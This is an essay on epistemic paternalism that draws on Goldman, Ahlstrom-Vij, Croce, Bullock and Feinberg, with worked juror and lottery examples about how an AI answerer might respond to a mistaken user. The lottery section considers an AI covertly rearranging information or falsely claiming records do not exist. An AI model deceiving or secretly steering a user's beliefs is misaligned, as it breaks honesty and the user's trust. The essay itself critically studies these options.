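# Epistemic paternalism and when an AI may shape a person's beliefs for their own benefit

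## What epistemic paternalism is, and how it arises for an AI that answers questions

Paternalism is interference with a person's freedom, without their consent, for their own good. Standard examples are laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets and rules against swimming at a beach with no lifeguard. Epistemic paternalism is interference with how a person inquires or makes up their mind, without their consent, to improve their beliefs. The usual example is a judge who keeps a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors tend to read too much into them.

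Philosophers have debated the practice since Alvin Goldman published a paper on it in 1991, mostly using examples from institutions such as courts, schools and hospitals. An AI answerer, meaning an AI system whose job is to answer questions in words, raises the issue on a smaller scale and far more often. The person asking (the asker) may hold a false belief that a plain answer would strengthen. The asker can also express a wish about what the answer should or should not contain, for example by typing "do not correct me" in the same message as the question. Such wishes are mostly missing from the older examples, since judges do not ask jurors whether they would like to see a defendant's criminal record.

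### Three conditions

Both defenders and critics of epistemic paternalism mostly use the definition in Ahlstrom-Vij's *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), a book that defends the practice. The definition has three conditions, which Croce sets out with examples in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*. The interference condition requires an act or omission that limits a person's freedom to inquire however they see fit. A health department meets it by making clinicians use a statistical prediction model, since they must then collect the information the model needs and base their diagnoses on its output. The non-consultation condition requires that the interferer act regardless of what the person thinks about the interference. Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, give the example of a school curriculum chosen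 without asking the students what should be in it. The improvement condition requires that the interferer aim to make the person epistemically better off, that is, as a believer or knower. A judge meets it by trying to bring jurors to the true verdict.

The improvement condition concerns only the interferer's aim. Someone who interferes to help another person but leaves them more confused has still acted paternalistically, though probably without justification.

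Philosophers disagree about what makes someone epistemically "better off". Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij are veritists, who hold that having true beliefs and avoiding false ones is the only basic good of inquiry. Croce also counts better understanding and stronger intellectual virtues. On this broader view, a teacher who withholds the solution to a geometry problem so that the student develops analytical skill leaves the student epistemically better off, even though the student has one fewer true belief.

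### From withheld evidence to any interference

Goldman's 1991 account was narrower. He began from the requirement of total evidence, a popular principle in epistemology that tells people to use all the relevant evidence when they make up their minds. One version applies to anyone who controls what evidence another person sees, and Goldman pointed out that courts and other institutions routinely break that version. He argued that the controller may sometimes hold back evidence if doing so makes the other person more likely to believe the truth.

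As a definition, this covers only withholding evidence, and only for the sake of true belief. In *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson argues that both limits exclude cases people would naturally call epistemic paternalism, but grants that Goldman was entitled to study a narrower topic. The limit to true belief assumes veritism, which is controversial, so Jackson replaces it with the person's "own epistemic good". The limit to withholding excludes cases of supplying unwanted evidence. If you tell a friend how a film ends when they don't want to know, you give them a true belief they did not want. That looks like epistemic paternalism too, so the definition has to cover interference with inquiry in general, which brings it close to Ahlstrom-Vij's.

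Goldman's paper is perhaps broader than the definition people take from it. Croce finds two features of epistemic paternalism in its later pages. A more reliable party protects a less reliable one from error, and in doing so substitutes its judgment for theirs. Neither feature requires withholding information. Goldman's examples also included school curricula, advertising rules and news coverage.

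The wide definition also has a problem, which Jackson illustrates with the example of writing a book. Someone publishes a book on the philosophy of mind, a professor assigns it, and the students learn a good deal and some change their views. The author has affected the students' inquiry, none of them consented to the writing of the book, and they are epistemically better off for it. Every condition seems to hold, yet writing a book does not look paternalistic.

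Jackson tries several repairs. Requiring that the interference be intentional is sensible, because everyone withholds almost everything they know from almost everyone else, and nobody thinks of that as paternalism. But this doesn't exclude the book, whose author presumably meant to improve somebody's beliefs. Requiring a particular target would be a mistake, since a government that walls off a dangerous stretch of a mountain path acts paternalistically towards hikers in general. Consent is more promising. A student who finds the book in a library chooses to read it, which suggests that the relevant consent is to reading the book, not to its being written. The last repair is to require that the interference be significant. Interferences range from a neighbour telling you more about their day than you wanted to hear, through a pamphlet pressed into your hand and a lecture that leaves out the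 other side, to lying and brainwashing. Jackson ends near a definition that requires *intentional and significant* interference, and concedes that neither "significant" nor "consent" yet has a satisfactory account.

Kitsik, in *Epistemic paternalism via conceptual engineering*, instead keeps the wide definition as a convenient stipulation, accepts that it covers many harmless acts (rounding off the time for a stranger may be one), and then asks separately which acts are objectionable. This seems better, because it leaves the moral question to argument instead of settling it by definition. It does require care with the term, because "epistemic paternalism" can describe a practice or name the thesis that the practice is sometimes justified, as Bernal and Axtell (2020) point out in *Epistemic Paternalism*, a collection of essays. Someone can describe the judge's ruling as epistemically paternalistic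 and still think it wrong, or think it obviously right.

### Forms, competence and motive

In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock, a critic of epistemic paternalism, classifies the ways of interfering with inquiry. Jackson adds to the list.

Goldman's form of epistemic paternalism is withholding information. The opposite form is telling people things they don't want to know, as when a doctor tells a patient about a condition the patient asked not to hear about. Bullock's milder example is a smoker who has chosen a "rockstar" life and would rather not see a health warning on every packet.

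Other interferences change the order or framing of the facts but not the facts themselves. The order in which people receive evidence often affects what they conclude, so a clinic influences its patients when it puts the most important facts about a treatment at the top of the page. Kitsik describes a doctor who says that the chance of surviving an operation is 99%, rather than the equivalent statement that the chance of dying is 1%, because the patient is then more likely to agree. Jackson also imagines a philosophy teacher who presents two theories fairly but dwells on the value of simplicity and keeps quiet about explanatory power, so that the class comes to favour the simpler theory.

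Another form is deception, which can help people learn. Teachers may falsely present Newtonian mechanics as the complete account of motion because students who have mastered it find quantum mechanics easier later. Bullock's list ends with coercion, such as a threat that makes someone study a claim until they believe it.

Two further distinctions matter for an AI that answers questions. The first depends on the person's competence. An interference is soft when the person's capacity to decide about their own inquiry is impaired or undeveloped, as with a young child, and hard when that capacity is intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* illustrates the general distinction with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. Someone who cannot warn him in a language he understands may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage.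 If he does know, a soft paternalist lets him go, while a hard paternalist will sometimes keep holding him.

The boundary between soft and hard paternalism is less clear for beliefs than for bridges. Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, describes Jerry, who is shortlisting job applicants and has a bias against women that he cannot see. His colleague Kate gives him CVs with the identifying details removed. Jerry is a competent adult by any ordinary test, but he is not competent to judge how he should evaluate these applicants, and he would probably deny the bias if Kate told him about it. Croce admits he has no ready answer about where such cases belong. This is a serious difficulty. Almost no one who holds a false belief can see that it is false, so if blindness to one's own error were enough to make an interference soft, very few hard cases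 would be left.

The other distinction concerns motive. Bullock calls an interference unmixed when its only reason is the person's epistemic improvement, and mixed when other reasons contribute. The jury case is normally mixed, since courts want true verdicts for the sake of justice. Jackson imagines that jurors with false beliefs were somehow the ones who convicted the guilty and freed the innocent. The judge would then lose most of the motive for improving their beliefs. Lessons on drugs and rules on advertising are similar, because people care about the beliefs for what the believers will go on to do. Jackson draws a dilemma from this. If epistemic paternalism has to be unmixed, it hardly ever happens outside a few classrooms. If it may be mixed, it is hard to distinguish from ordinary paternalism that works through information. Ahlstrom-Vij's definition allows mixed motives, so it covers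 these real cases but leaves the line between the two kinds of paternalism unclear.

### Not being asked, and having said no

Acting "without consent" can mean that the person has refused, or that they have expressed no view, perhaps because they do not know that anything is going on. These situations call for different treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes acting without consent from acting against it, and uses the first, weaker condition in its definition.

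Bullock words the non-consultation condition as requiring that the interferer "does not consult" the person, which fits the silent case best. Jackson objects that this leaves out the worse case: if I ask whether you mind, you say that you do, and I go ahead anyway, I have consulted you but am still being paternalistic. The objection applies more to Bullock's wording than to Ahlstrom-Vij's condition, which by Kitsik's account covers people who "are asked but then not listened to". Croce also reads Ahlstrom-Vij as including an interferer who knows what the person wants and disregards it.

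Interference is harder to justify when the person has refused it. If the person has said nothing, someone who interferes can suppose, often rightly, that they would not mind or would be grateful afterwards, but a refusal rules out that assumption. Philosophers still disagree about how much weight a refusal should carry. Croce imagines a bone-marrow donor who asks not to hear about any side effects. The operation goes well, and the doctor, knowing the donor is a hypochondriac, passes on the good news anyway. Croce treats the donor's request as a weak reason that the benefit of knowing can override, while Bullock gives such requests much more weight.

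Two papers on AI assistants reach opposite verdicts on examples of the silent case, in which the user has neither asked for a correction nor refused one. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for whether assistants support their users' control over their own lives, includes prompts in which a simulated user supplies a dense paragraph containing one false statement and makes no request. An assistant does well if it corrects the statement, on the reasoning that misinformed people act against their own goals. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) warns that in note-taking, brainstorming or emotional support, a model may correct statements that the user only wanted it to record or quote, and treats this as a behaviour to reduce before deployment.

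### The lottery case

One small case, in which the asker refuses an explanation, can illustrate most of the argument. Someone believes that lottery numbers that haven't come up for a long time are "due". They ask for a list of the numbers that have gone the longest without being drawn, and add, "don't lecture me about probability."

The belief is false for any fair lottery. If the machine draws 6 balls from 49, each number has a 6/49 chance, about 12%, of coming up in any given draw, whatever happened in earlier ones. Long gaps are still expected. The chance that a given number misses thirty draws in a row is (43/49)³⁰, or about 2%, so on average about one of the 49 numbers will have missed the last thirty draws. The list is therefore accurate and easy to compile, but it doesn't help anyone choose numbers. To this asker, it will look like support for the belief. That makes it misleading evidence,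 meaning true and relevant information that moves a person away from the truth, often because they give it too much weight.

Suppose also that the asker is a competent adult who spends a few pounds a week, so that the case is hard and not soft and little money is at stake. And suppose that where a reply departs from the bare request, it does so for the sake of the asker's beliefs. A company that blocked the list to stay clear of gambling law would be protecting itself, which is a different matter. The AI answerer could then reply in any of five ways:

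- (a) It gives the list and nothing else.
- (b) It gives the list with one sentence of correction, for instance that a number's past absence does not change its chance in the next draw.
- (c) It withholds the list, because the list feeds the error.
- (d) It gives the list but arranges it to weaken the belief, without saying so. It might print the numbers in numerical order, so that none sits at the top looking most overdue, and set beside each one a longer gap from earlier years, so that the present gap looks ordinary.
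- (e) It says, falsely, that no records of past draws exist.

Reply (a) is not epistemic paternalism because it does not aim to make the person better off. Replies (b) to (e) correspond to unwanted disclosure, withholding, framing and deception.

The asker's stated wish applies most directly to (b), although one sentence may or may not amount to a lecture. Jackson asks what exactly a person has to consent to, and we can equally ask what exactly this person has refused. Reply (c) need not mention probability, so it can follow the instruction literally and still withhold the one thing the asker requested. The asker has said nothing about (d) or (e), most likely because it never occurred to them that an answer might be arranged for their benefit or might be a lie.

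## The case for improving people's beliefs without asking them

Goldman starts his 1991 defence of epistemic paternalism by denying that a duty to use all your own evidence implies a duty to share all of it with other people.

### Using evidence and handing it over

Using all your evidence is a good policy because beliefs that rest on more evidence tend to be closer to the truth. This is a reason to give other people all the evidence only if they will weigh it sensibly. You can at least try to give your own evidence its proper weight, but when you pass it on, you have to predict how someone else will weigh it, and sometimes it will predictably mislead them.

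Goldman's main example was the American jury trial. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger that it will mislead the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (Pritchard 2013) quotes Goldman comparing the people who wrote these rules to parents who keep dangerous toys away from children, since both protect others from their own "folly".

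Bullock notes that Goldman's other examples, such as school curricula and advertising rules, are justified partly because people do better without false or confusing information. A chemistry teacher doesn't present all the evidence that once persuaded people that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston and let the class decide. Regulators ban misleading advertisements partly because shoppers have difficulty finding accurate information themselves.

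The jury is the hardest of these examples to dismiss. Pupils are children, so restricting what they learn is mostly soft paternalism, and advertising rules mainly remove false or misleading claims. Jurors, however, are competent adults, and a defendant's criminal record is both true and relevant. Bernal and Axtell raise the complication that people who agree to serve on a jury arguably also accept the court's rules. Someone who asks an AI a question has not accepted any comparable rules.

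Goldman proposed judging kinds of practice, more than single decisions, by whether they tend to produce true beliefs. He also recognised limits on withholding information, even where it might help somebody. Bernal and Axtell list these limits as the status and power of whoever controls the information, how far the control reaches, and the rights of citizens. A trial does fairly well on these. The judge controls information in one case, the lawyers on both sides usually know what the jury has not heard, and a higher court can review the ruling. A government office that applied the same policy to newspapers would have much more power and much less supervision.

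### Why free evidence usually helps

The intuition that more evidence can't hurt has a proof behind it. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, showed in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who updates correctly. Suppose you have to choose one of several options, and can first look at some evidence at no cost. Write P(e) for the probability that you will find e, and V(a, e) for the value you would expect from option a once you had found e. If you choose without looking, you have to pick a single option to cover every possible finding, so the best you can expect is

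max over a of [ Σ P(e) × V(a, e) ].

If you look first, you can pick the best option for each finding, so you can expect

Σ P(e) × [ max over a of V(a, e) ].

The expected value of looking at the evidence before you choose cannot be lower than that of choosing now, because you could always look and then do what you would have done anyway. It is higher whenever there is a real chance of finding something that would make a different option better.

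The result also applies to beliefs if we treat a degree of belief as the option and its accuracy as the value. A standard measure of inaccuracy is squared error, the square of the difference between a person's degree of belief in a claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who is 70% sure of a true claim has a squared error of (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09.

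Good's proof requires the person to weigh each finding at its true strength. Someone who overweights evidence picks the option that would be best if the evidence were stronger, rather than the best option given its true strength. They also can't fall back on ignoring the evidence, because they don't know that ignoring it would be better.

### A juror who overweights a past conviction

In a made-up example, a juror thinks the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so her degree of belief in guilt is 0.5. Sixty percent of guilty defendants have a past conviction, compared with 40% of innocent defendants. The judge has to decide whether the juror should learn if this defendant has one.

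If she hears nothing, her squared error is 0.5², or 0.25, whatever the truth is. (The judge has to stay silent in both cases. If silence always meant that there was a conviction, jurors could work it out.)

If she hears about the record and weighs it correctly, a conviction raises her credence in guilt to 0.6 and a clean record lowers it to 0.4. She then leans towards the correct verdict 60% of the time, and her expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The gain is small because a conviction is weak evidence, favouring guilt by odds of only 1.5 to 1.

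Now suppose she treats a conviction as odds of 6 to 1 for guilt, and a clean record as 6 to 1 against. Her belief goes to 6/7 or 1/7, and her expected squared error is 0.6 × (1/7)² + 0.4 × (6/7)², or about 0.306, which is higher than if she had heard nothing.

She can exaggerate the weight of the evidence somewhat and still benefit from it. If b is the probability she assigns to guilt after hearing of a past conviction, and she moves just as far in the other direction after hearing of a clean record, her expected squared error is 0.24 + (b − 0.6)². The evidence therefore helps her as long as b is between 0.5 and 0.7.

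| What the juror does | Her belief in guilt if there is a conviction | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Hears nothing | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Weighs the record correctly (1.5 to 1) | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Treats it as 7 to 3 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Treats it as 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.263 |
| Treats it as 6 to 1 | 0.857 | 0.306 |

The strength of the evidence also matters. Suppose 80% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent had some feature, making the correct odds 4 to 1, and the juror again multiplied the odds by four, to 16 to 1. Her expected squared error would be about 0.18, well below the 0.25 she would have without the evidence, so she should hear it despite her bias. Withholding evidence therefore improves accuracy mainly when people badly overrate weak evidence. This fits the courts' rule fairly well, since judges applying it weigh the danger of misleading the jury against the value of the evidence as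 proof.

The obvious alternative is to give the juror the evidence and explain the bias. If the explanation works, her error falls from 0.25 to 0.24. If it fails, her error rises to about 0.306. Because a failure adds more than five times as much error as a success removes, explaining is better than withholding only if the explanation works at least 85% of the time. Even a partial success may leave her worse off. An explanation that lowered her odds from 6:1 to 3:1 would remove much of the exaggeration, but her error would still be slightly higher than if the evidence had been withheld.

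This is a strong argument for withholding, but it covers only one belief on one occasion. In *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?*, Fratantonio argues that limiting someone's evidence can prevent particular mistakes and even give them knowledge, but that we should not expect it to make them a better reasoner overall. In one example, Jenny believes whatever she reads, history or fantasy. If her parents leave her only history books, she will learn when the Second World War ended but will be as credulous as before.

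Suppose the juror will later come across the same kind of evidence about someone else, with no judge to keep it from her, and that the lesson lasts if it works at all. Explaining now is then better than withholding if it works more than about 42% of the time, half the earlier figure. The threshold falls further if there are more such occasions. Pritchard gives a related reason to prefer explanation. He argues that even if true belief is the only basic good of inquiry, knowledge may be more useful in practice, so a paternalist has some reason to favour methods that produce knowledge and not just true belief. The case for withholding is therefore strongest when the decision is a one-off and the person is unlikely to meet such evidence again, which is more often true in a trial than in most of life.

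### Overconfidence and outside constraints

The juror would probably ask to hear about the record, though her bias would matter less if she could notice it and ask the judge to withhold the record. She believes a past conviction carries odds of 6 to 1, and if it did, learning about the record would cut her expected squared error from 0.25 to about 0.12. Given those odds, Good's theorem implies that she should want to hear it. The more a juror overrates the evidence, the more she will expect to gain from it, so asking jurors whether they want to hear it is a poor way to find the ones who would use it well.

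Ahlstrom-Vij's 2013 defence of epistemic paternalism starts from the claims that people are prone to bias and that they overestimate how well they reason. Some aids would reduce the bias, such as the statistical models that improve clinicians' diagnoses. But because people are overconfident, they see why others should use these aids and don't see why they should do so themselves. Many of the people who need help will therefore turn it down if given the choice. He concludes that we can't rely on people to correct themselves, and that someone else is sometimes justified in imposing the correction.

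Elga (2005), in *On overrating oneself... And knowing it*, argues that telling people about their overconfidence isn't enough to correct it. People who learn that most of us overrate ourselves should lower their opinion of their own abilities to compensate, but they don't.

Caring about accuracy may not help either. *Esoteric Reliabilism*, a later paper by Ahlstrom-Vij, cites empirical results suggesting that people committed to forming beliefs reliably tend to second-guess reliable rules of thumb, because they are too confident in their own judgement. Suppose a rule gives the right answer in 70% of cases, and a user overrides it in three cases out of ten, on hunches no better than a coin toss. If the rule does equally well in the cases she overrides, her accuracy falls to 64%, even though she intervened only to improve on the rule.

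The argument is weaker than it may look, because people do sometimes choose to constrain their own judgment. Scientists blind their own experiments, and many drivers follow a navigation system through a city they think they know. Overconfidence is a tendency, so it supports outside constraint only where people have had the chance to adopt a good aid and have mostly refused, though that would still cover quite a lot of cases.

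Ahlstrom-Vij also replies to people who think such constraints threaten independent thought. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon had defended freedom of expression by appeal to autonomy, and Goldman had already disputed this argument. According to Bernal and Axtell, Ahlstrom-Vij answers that epistemically paternalistic practices are meant to make it easier for people to form beliefs "in an informed manner". On his view, a juror who has not heard a prejudicial fact is better able to think the case through. He also rejects the idea that a good inquirer relies on nobody else. Even Bullock, who opposes him on most of this, thinks that ideal is unattractive and impossible to live up to.

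### Two tests

Ahlstrom-Vij does not think that every bias justifies interference. He proposes two tests, and holds that an interference is justified if it passes both.

The burden-of-proof test requires anyone who wants to interfere to show from the available evidence that it is "highly likely that everyone does or will benefit" from the interference, "compared to relevant alternatives", in the wording Croce quotes from the book. Interferers are presumably as prone to overconfidence as anyone else, which is a good reason to require evidence from them, not just assurances.

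If "everyone" is taken literally, the test rules out the juror example, the standard case of justified epistemic paternalism. A juror who would have weighed the record correctly loses a little accuracy when the judge withholds it, because their expected squared error is 0.25 instead of 0.24. But Croce reads Ahlstrom-Vij as having large-scale policies in mind and as treating the likelihood of benefit as a matter of statistics. That suggests a more workable reading, on which each person's prospects have to improve as far as anyone can tell beforehand. If a judge can't tell which jurors will overreact, and at least about 15% of them would treat the record as 6 to 1, every juror's prospects are better without it.

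The phrase about alternatives also requires withholding to work better than both full disclosure and disclosure with an explanation, which is why the 85% figure matters.

The alignment test requires that reasons unrelated to accuracy either favour the interference or be neutral. Ahlstrom-Vij imagines a government that controls the news media, the schools and much else, and uses this control to remove everything misleading from public view. In the passage that Bullock quotes, he grants that this might do "epistemic wonders for the citizenry" but says that we could still have very strong reasons to object.

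The alignment test requires knowing only whether each reason counts for or against intervening, not how strong it is. Ahlstrom-Vij avoids the more natural approach of adding up the benefits and subtracting the harms because he doubts that there is always a common scale for comparing, for example, a gain in accuracy with distress or unfairness to a third party.

Because the alignment test avoids weighing reasons against each other, a trivial reason against interfering can block a large benefit. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that there are such exceptions and, as Croce reports, thinks they are rare. Bullock objects that a person's claim to run their own mind always counts against interfering. Given the exceptions, passing both tests is best treated as enough to justify an interference, but not as necessary. An interference that fails alignment over something minor might still be justified, but its defender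 then has to do the weighing that the test was supposed to avoid.

### Who may interfere

Goldman thought we should accept an instance of epistemic paternalism only if we have grounds for thinking the person in control is an expert. Croce argues that expertise is neither necessary nor sufficient. On Croce's reading, Goldman's expert in a field is someone who has true answers to its core questions or can find them. This definition covers knowledge of the subject but not knowledge of the person the expert wants to help.

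Croce's main example is a student working on a famous mathematical problem. He knows it has been solved but not how, and he has decided to treat it as open so that he will understand it deeply. His supervisor, a leading mathematician, stops at his desk and tells him the answer before he can speak. She is an expert, her answer is true, and she means well. But she has not considered what the student would have gained by carrying on, so she has no good reason to think that telling him is better than leaving him alone.

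The other half of the argument uses an earlier version of the case of the biased recruiter and the anonymous CVs. In this version, both colleagues have worked in recruitment for decades, so the one who removes the names is not the greater expert. Her only advantage is that she can see a bias that he can't, and Croce thinks this is enough.

Croce requires three things of an interferer instead. They must be better placed than the other person on the matter in question, even if only locally, as the recruiter is. Their decision must come from competent judgement, not luck. Croce imagines a doctor who tells a patient good news he had asked not to hear, without knowing that someone has swapped his test result for another patient's. The two results happen to be identical, so what she says is true, but her interference isn't justified. Finally, the interferer needs abilities directed at the other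 person. These include noticing what that person needs and can use, intellectual empathy, skill in drawing out answers, and the practical wisdom to see when other kinds of reasons count against interfering.

In another version of the recruitment case, whether the colleague is justified depends on practical wisdom. She gives the biased recruiter the anonymous CVs even though she knows that he is suspicious of everyone and that doing so will destroy his trust in her. His judgement of the applicants improves as much as before, but Croce holds that she is no longer justified, because she has ignored the damage to their working relationship.

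Croce also relaxes the burden of proof. A teacher or doctor may have good grounds for thinking that an interference will help a particular person, even without statistics about people in general. He requires strong reasons to believe that this person will benefit more from the interference than from the alternatives.

The two standards of evidence give different results for an AI answerer. It very likely knows more probability theory than someone who thinks that lottery numbers can be due, so it would count as an expert by Goldman's definition. But Croce's standard is hard to meet because the AI may know almost nothing about the asker beyond a single message. The asker could be a regular player, a teacher preparing a lesson on this mistake, or someone trying to settle a bet. Ahlstrom-Vij's statistical standard might be easier, since a company that runs an AI answerer could compare the effects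 of different replies over thousands of conversations. The company would have to measure whether people's beliefs became more accurate, not just whether they liked the reply.

### The five replies under these tests

In the lottery case, the asker wants a list of "due" numbers and no lecture. Giving only the list is not paternalistic, so it does not have to pass these tests. But any other reply has to be better than the alternatives, including the bare list.

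The lie is the easiest to reject. Telling the asker that no records of past draws exist gives them a new false belief without correcting the old one. It is hard to see how anyone could show that this would probably leave them better informed, and it also fails the alignment test because of the ordinary reasons against lying.

Withholding the list looks more promising, and at first the case for it seems stronger than the case for withholding a criminal record. A criminal record is weak evidence of guilt, but a number's absence from recent draws is no evidence about the next one. An asker who weighed the list properly would therefore predict the next draw no better, and one who overrated it would predict less accurately. If only predictions of the next draw mattered, explaining could at best do as well as withholding.

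But the asker's main error is the general belief that absent numbers are due, and withholding the list doesn't correct it. Suppose askers are 80% sure of this belief. Since it is false, their squared error is 0.8², or 0.64. Now suppose the AI gives them the list with a one-sentence correction. The correction lowers confidence to 20% for one asker in four, while the list raises it to 90% for the other three. The average squared error is then about 0.62, slightly better than if the AI had refused. These figures are invented, and the real success rate could be lower, but they show that a correction aimed at a belief people already hold can fail most of the time and still leave them more accurate on average than withholding the list would.

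Withholding has other disadvantages here. A judge can usually keep a fact out of a courtroom, but lottery players can find lists of overdue numbers on many websites. Withholding also denies the asker the true beliefs about past draws that they wanted, which a veritist has to count as a loss. There are non-epistemic reasons against it too, since the request was harmless and a refusal gives the asker some cause to trust the AI less. Withholding probably fails both tests.

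The rearranged list is harder to judge. The longer gaps from earlier years might make the present ones look ordinary, or they might make people think that a number is near its limit and will come up soon. Without evidence of which effect occurs, the burden of proof is not met. A company could run the experiment, though, and might find that the arrangement works.

The decision would then depend on alignment. Neither test contains a separate rule against secrecy, so a defender who dislikes the rearranged list has to count the secrecy as a moral reason against it, or point to the trust the AI answerer would lose if the asker found out. In Croce's recruitment case, the colleague reveals the applicants' identities once the shortlist is done, so the biased recruiter has a chance to see what she did. The asker would get no such chance. I suspect many people who accept the jury rule would object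 here, and the tests give them fewer grounds for objecting than they might expect.

The list with one sentence of correction is the best option. The asker gets everything they requested, and the correction takes only a few seconds to read. If it sometimes works and seldom backfires, it improves accuracy on average compared with the bare list. The money the asker might save is a small additional reason to include it.

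If "don't lecture me about probability" rules out even a one-sentence correction, the asker's wish is a reason against correcting, and the reply fails the alignment test as Ahlstrom-Vij states it. A defender could answer that this is one of the exceptions, where a weak reason should give way to a larger benefit, as Croce argues about the bone-marrow donor who asked not to hear about side effects. But the benefit is smaller here than it was for the donor, who was worrying about his health.

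The wish also affects how much the person is likely to benefit. Someone who asks in advance not to hear about probability has probably heard the standard correction and didn't accept it. By Croce's standard, an interferer should notice this, because it makes the same correction less likely to work now.

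## The objection that a person's mind is theirs to govern

On Croce's account, the words "don't lecture me about probability" are mostly a sign that another correction would do little good. Critics of epistemic paternalism think such a refusal is also a decision that others must respect. A surgeon has to respect a competent adult's refusal of an operation, even if the operation would have worked. The critics think people can likewise decide what others may do to their beliefs. They usually make this argument in terms of autonomy, a word that covers two quite different ideas.

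### Self-reliance and sovereignty

One view is that people should think for themselves. Bullock quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's version, in which the epistemically autonomous person "accepts only what she has found out for herself". Judges, teachers and AI systems that answer questions all get in the way of that ideal. Defenders of epistemic paternalism reply, and Bullock agrees, that nobody could meet it, since people know even their own birthdays only because someone told them. Damage to this kind of autonomy is therefore only a very weak reason against an interference.

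The reply works against complete self-reliance, but some accounts of epistemic autonomy are less demanding. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, also reject self-reliance as an ideal and treat autonomy as a matter of degree. On their account, people have more of it when they figure things out themselves, but also when they trust others for good reasons, believe conscientiously, and form beliefs without bypassing their own abilities. A nine-year-old who uses the writing tool Grammarly has very little autonomy, while a professional editor who uses it keeps a good deal. By this standard, the rearranged lottery list would reduce the asker's autonomy if it bypassed their reasoning, while a plain correction that they could check would reduce it little or not at all.

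The other idea is personal sovereignty, a competent person's right to decide what others may do within that person's domain. John Stuart Mill claimed it for thought as well as action, in a line that Kitsik quotes: "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1983) develops the comparison with the sovereignty of states. He points out that "autonomy" can mean the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, an ideal of character, or the sovereign authority to govern oneself. Unlike the capacity, the authority doesn't come in degrees.

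A patient who believes everything her doctor tells her can still be sovereign over her own mind, just as a country that imports most of its food and takes advice from foreign economists is still sovereign as long as it decides whether to continue. The fact that everyone depends on other people therefore doesn't answer this objection.

Feinberg treats personal sovereignty as strictly as national sovereignty. A single foreign fishing boat in a nation's waters violates its sovereignty, though less seriously than a squadron of jets over the capital, and no gain in convenience or efficiency justifies the violation. He advises liberals who don't want to fight over trivial matters to draw the personal domain more narrowly rather than accept small violations. He includes in that domain the body, privacy, property and at least the major decisions of a life. He takes privacy to include a right to decide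 "what enters my experience", but this right shrinks in public places, where nobody can complain about the noise of a busy street.

It isn't obvious whether a belief about lottery numbers falls within a person's sovereign domain. It is hardly a major life decision, but it mainly affects the person who holds it, and Feinberg, following Mill, starts from that feature when he looks for the domain's boundary. If the belief is inside, even one unwanted sentence about probability violates the person's sovereignty.

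The analogy between beliefs and bodies is also imperfect because people can get through a day without surgery but not without others changing their beliefs. Sovereignty over one's mind therefore has to rule out particular kinds of influence rather than require consent to every influence, and the critics disagree about which kinds to rule out.

Feinberg distinguishes four ways of relating a person's right to decide to that person's own good. The right might exist only so far as using it does people good. It might coincide with their good in every case. It might be as basic as their good and take priority when the two conflict, which is the pure sovereignty view. Or the two might have equal standing, so that one has to balance them case by case. Feinberg thinks Mill mostly held the first view, because Mill believed that adults usually know their own interests and circumstances better than any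 official does. This reasoning fits the lottery case poorly, because the asker knows better than anyone why they play, but not how likely a number is to come up. A critic who wants to protect someone's right to keep a plainly mistaken belief needs the pure sovereignty view or the balancing view.

### Scanlon's argument and Goldman's answer

Thomas Scanlon's *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972) made an argument of this kind about governments. Scanlon asked what powers citizens could grant a state while still regarding themselves as autonomous, which for him included being sovereign in deciding what to believe. He argued that citizens could not let the state ban speech merely because listeners would come to believe something false or be persuaded that some harmful act was worth doing. Either ban would replace their judgement with the state's. Goldman defines epistemic paternalism in almost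 the same words, as what happens when people who control communication "interpose their own judgment" rather than letting the audience use its own.

According to Bernal and Axtell, Goldman answers that some rules that keep people ignorant are good for them, such as those that blind scientists to parts of their own experiments. He grants that history gives strong reasons for caution about state control of information, but calls paternalism by isolated individuals "quite a different matter". Ahlstrom-Vij adds that Scanlon's approach seems to apply only to governments that restrict what citizens express, and that many epistemically paternalistic practices look nothing like that.

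Both replies show that Scanlon's principle doesn't apply to a judge ruling on evidence or an AI choosing its own words, but not that only governments can wrong people by managing their beliefs. A friend has no political power, yet you would still have a complaint if they read your mail and removed the letters likely to mislead you.

In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, Scanlon says he came to think his theory "mistaken in important respects", although he still prefers autonomy theories of free speech to theories that base it on democracy. His change of mind weakens the 1972 argument more than it weakens the objection from sovereignty, which other critics have since made without relying on his theory.

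### Bullock's dilemma

Bullock asks why better beliefs would be worth imposing on anyone. Ordinary paternalists can say that a helmet law protects people's wellbeing, and nobody doubts that wellbeing matters. Epistemic paternalists can say either that better beliefs contribute to wellbeing or that they matter in themselves. Bullock argues that both answers fail.

If better beliefs matter for the sake of wellbeing, epistemic paternalism is ordinary paternalism that works through beliefs. It would be arbitrary to say that interference is justified only when it improves wellbeing through better beliefs, just as it would be absurd to say that people may interfere with each other only to secure a good night's sleep. On this view, it must also sometimes be right to make people's beliefs worse, when doing so would make them better off.

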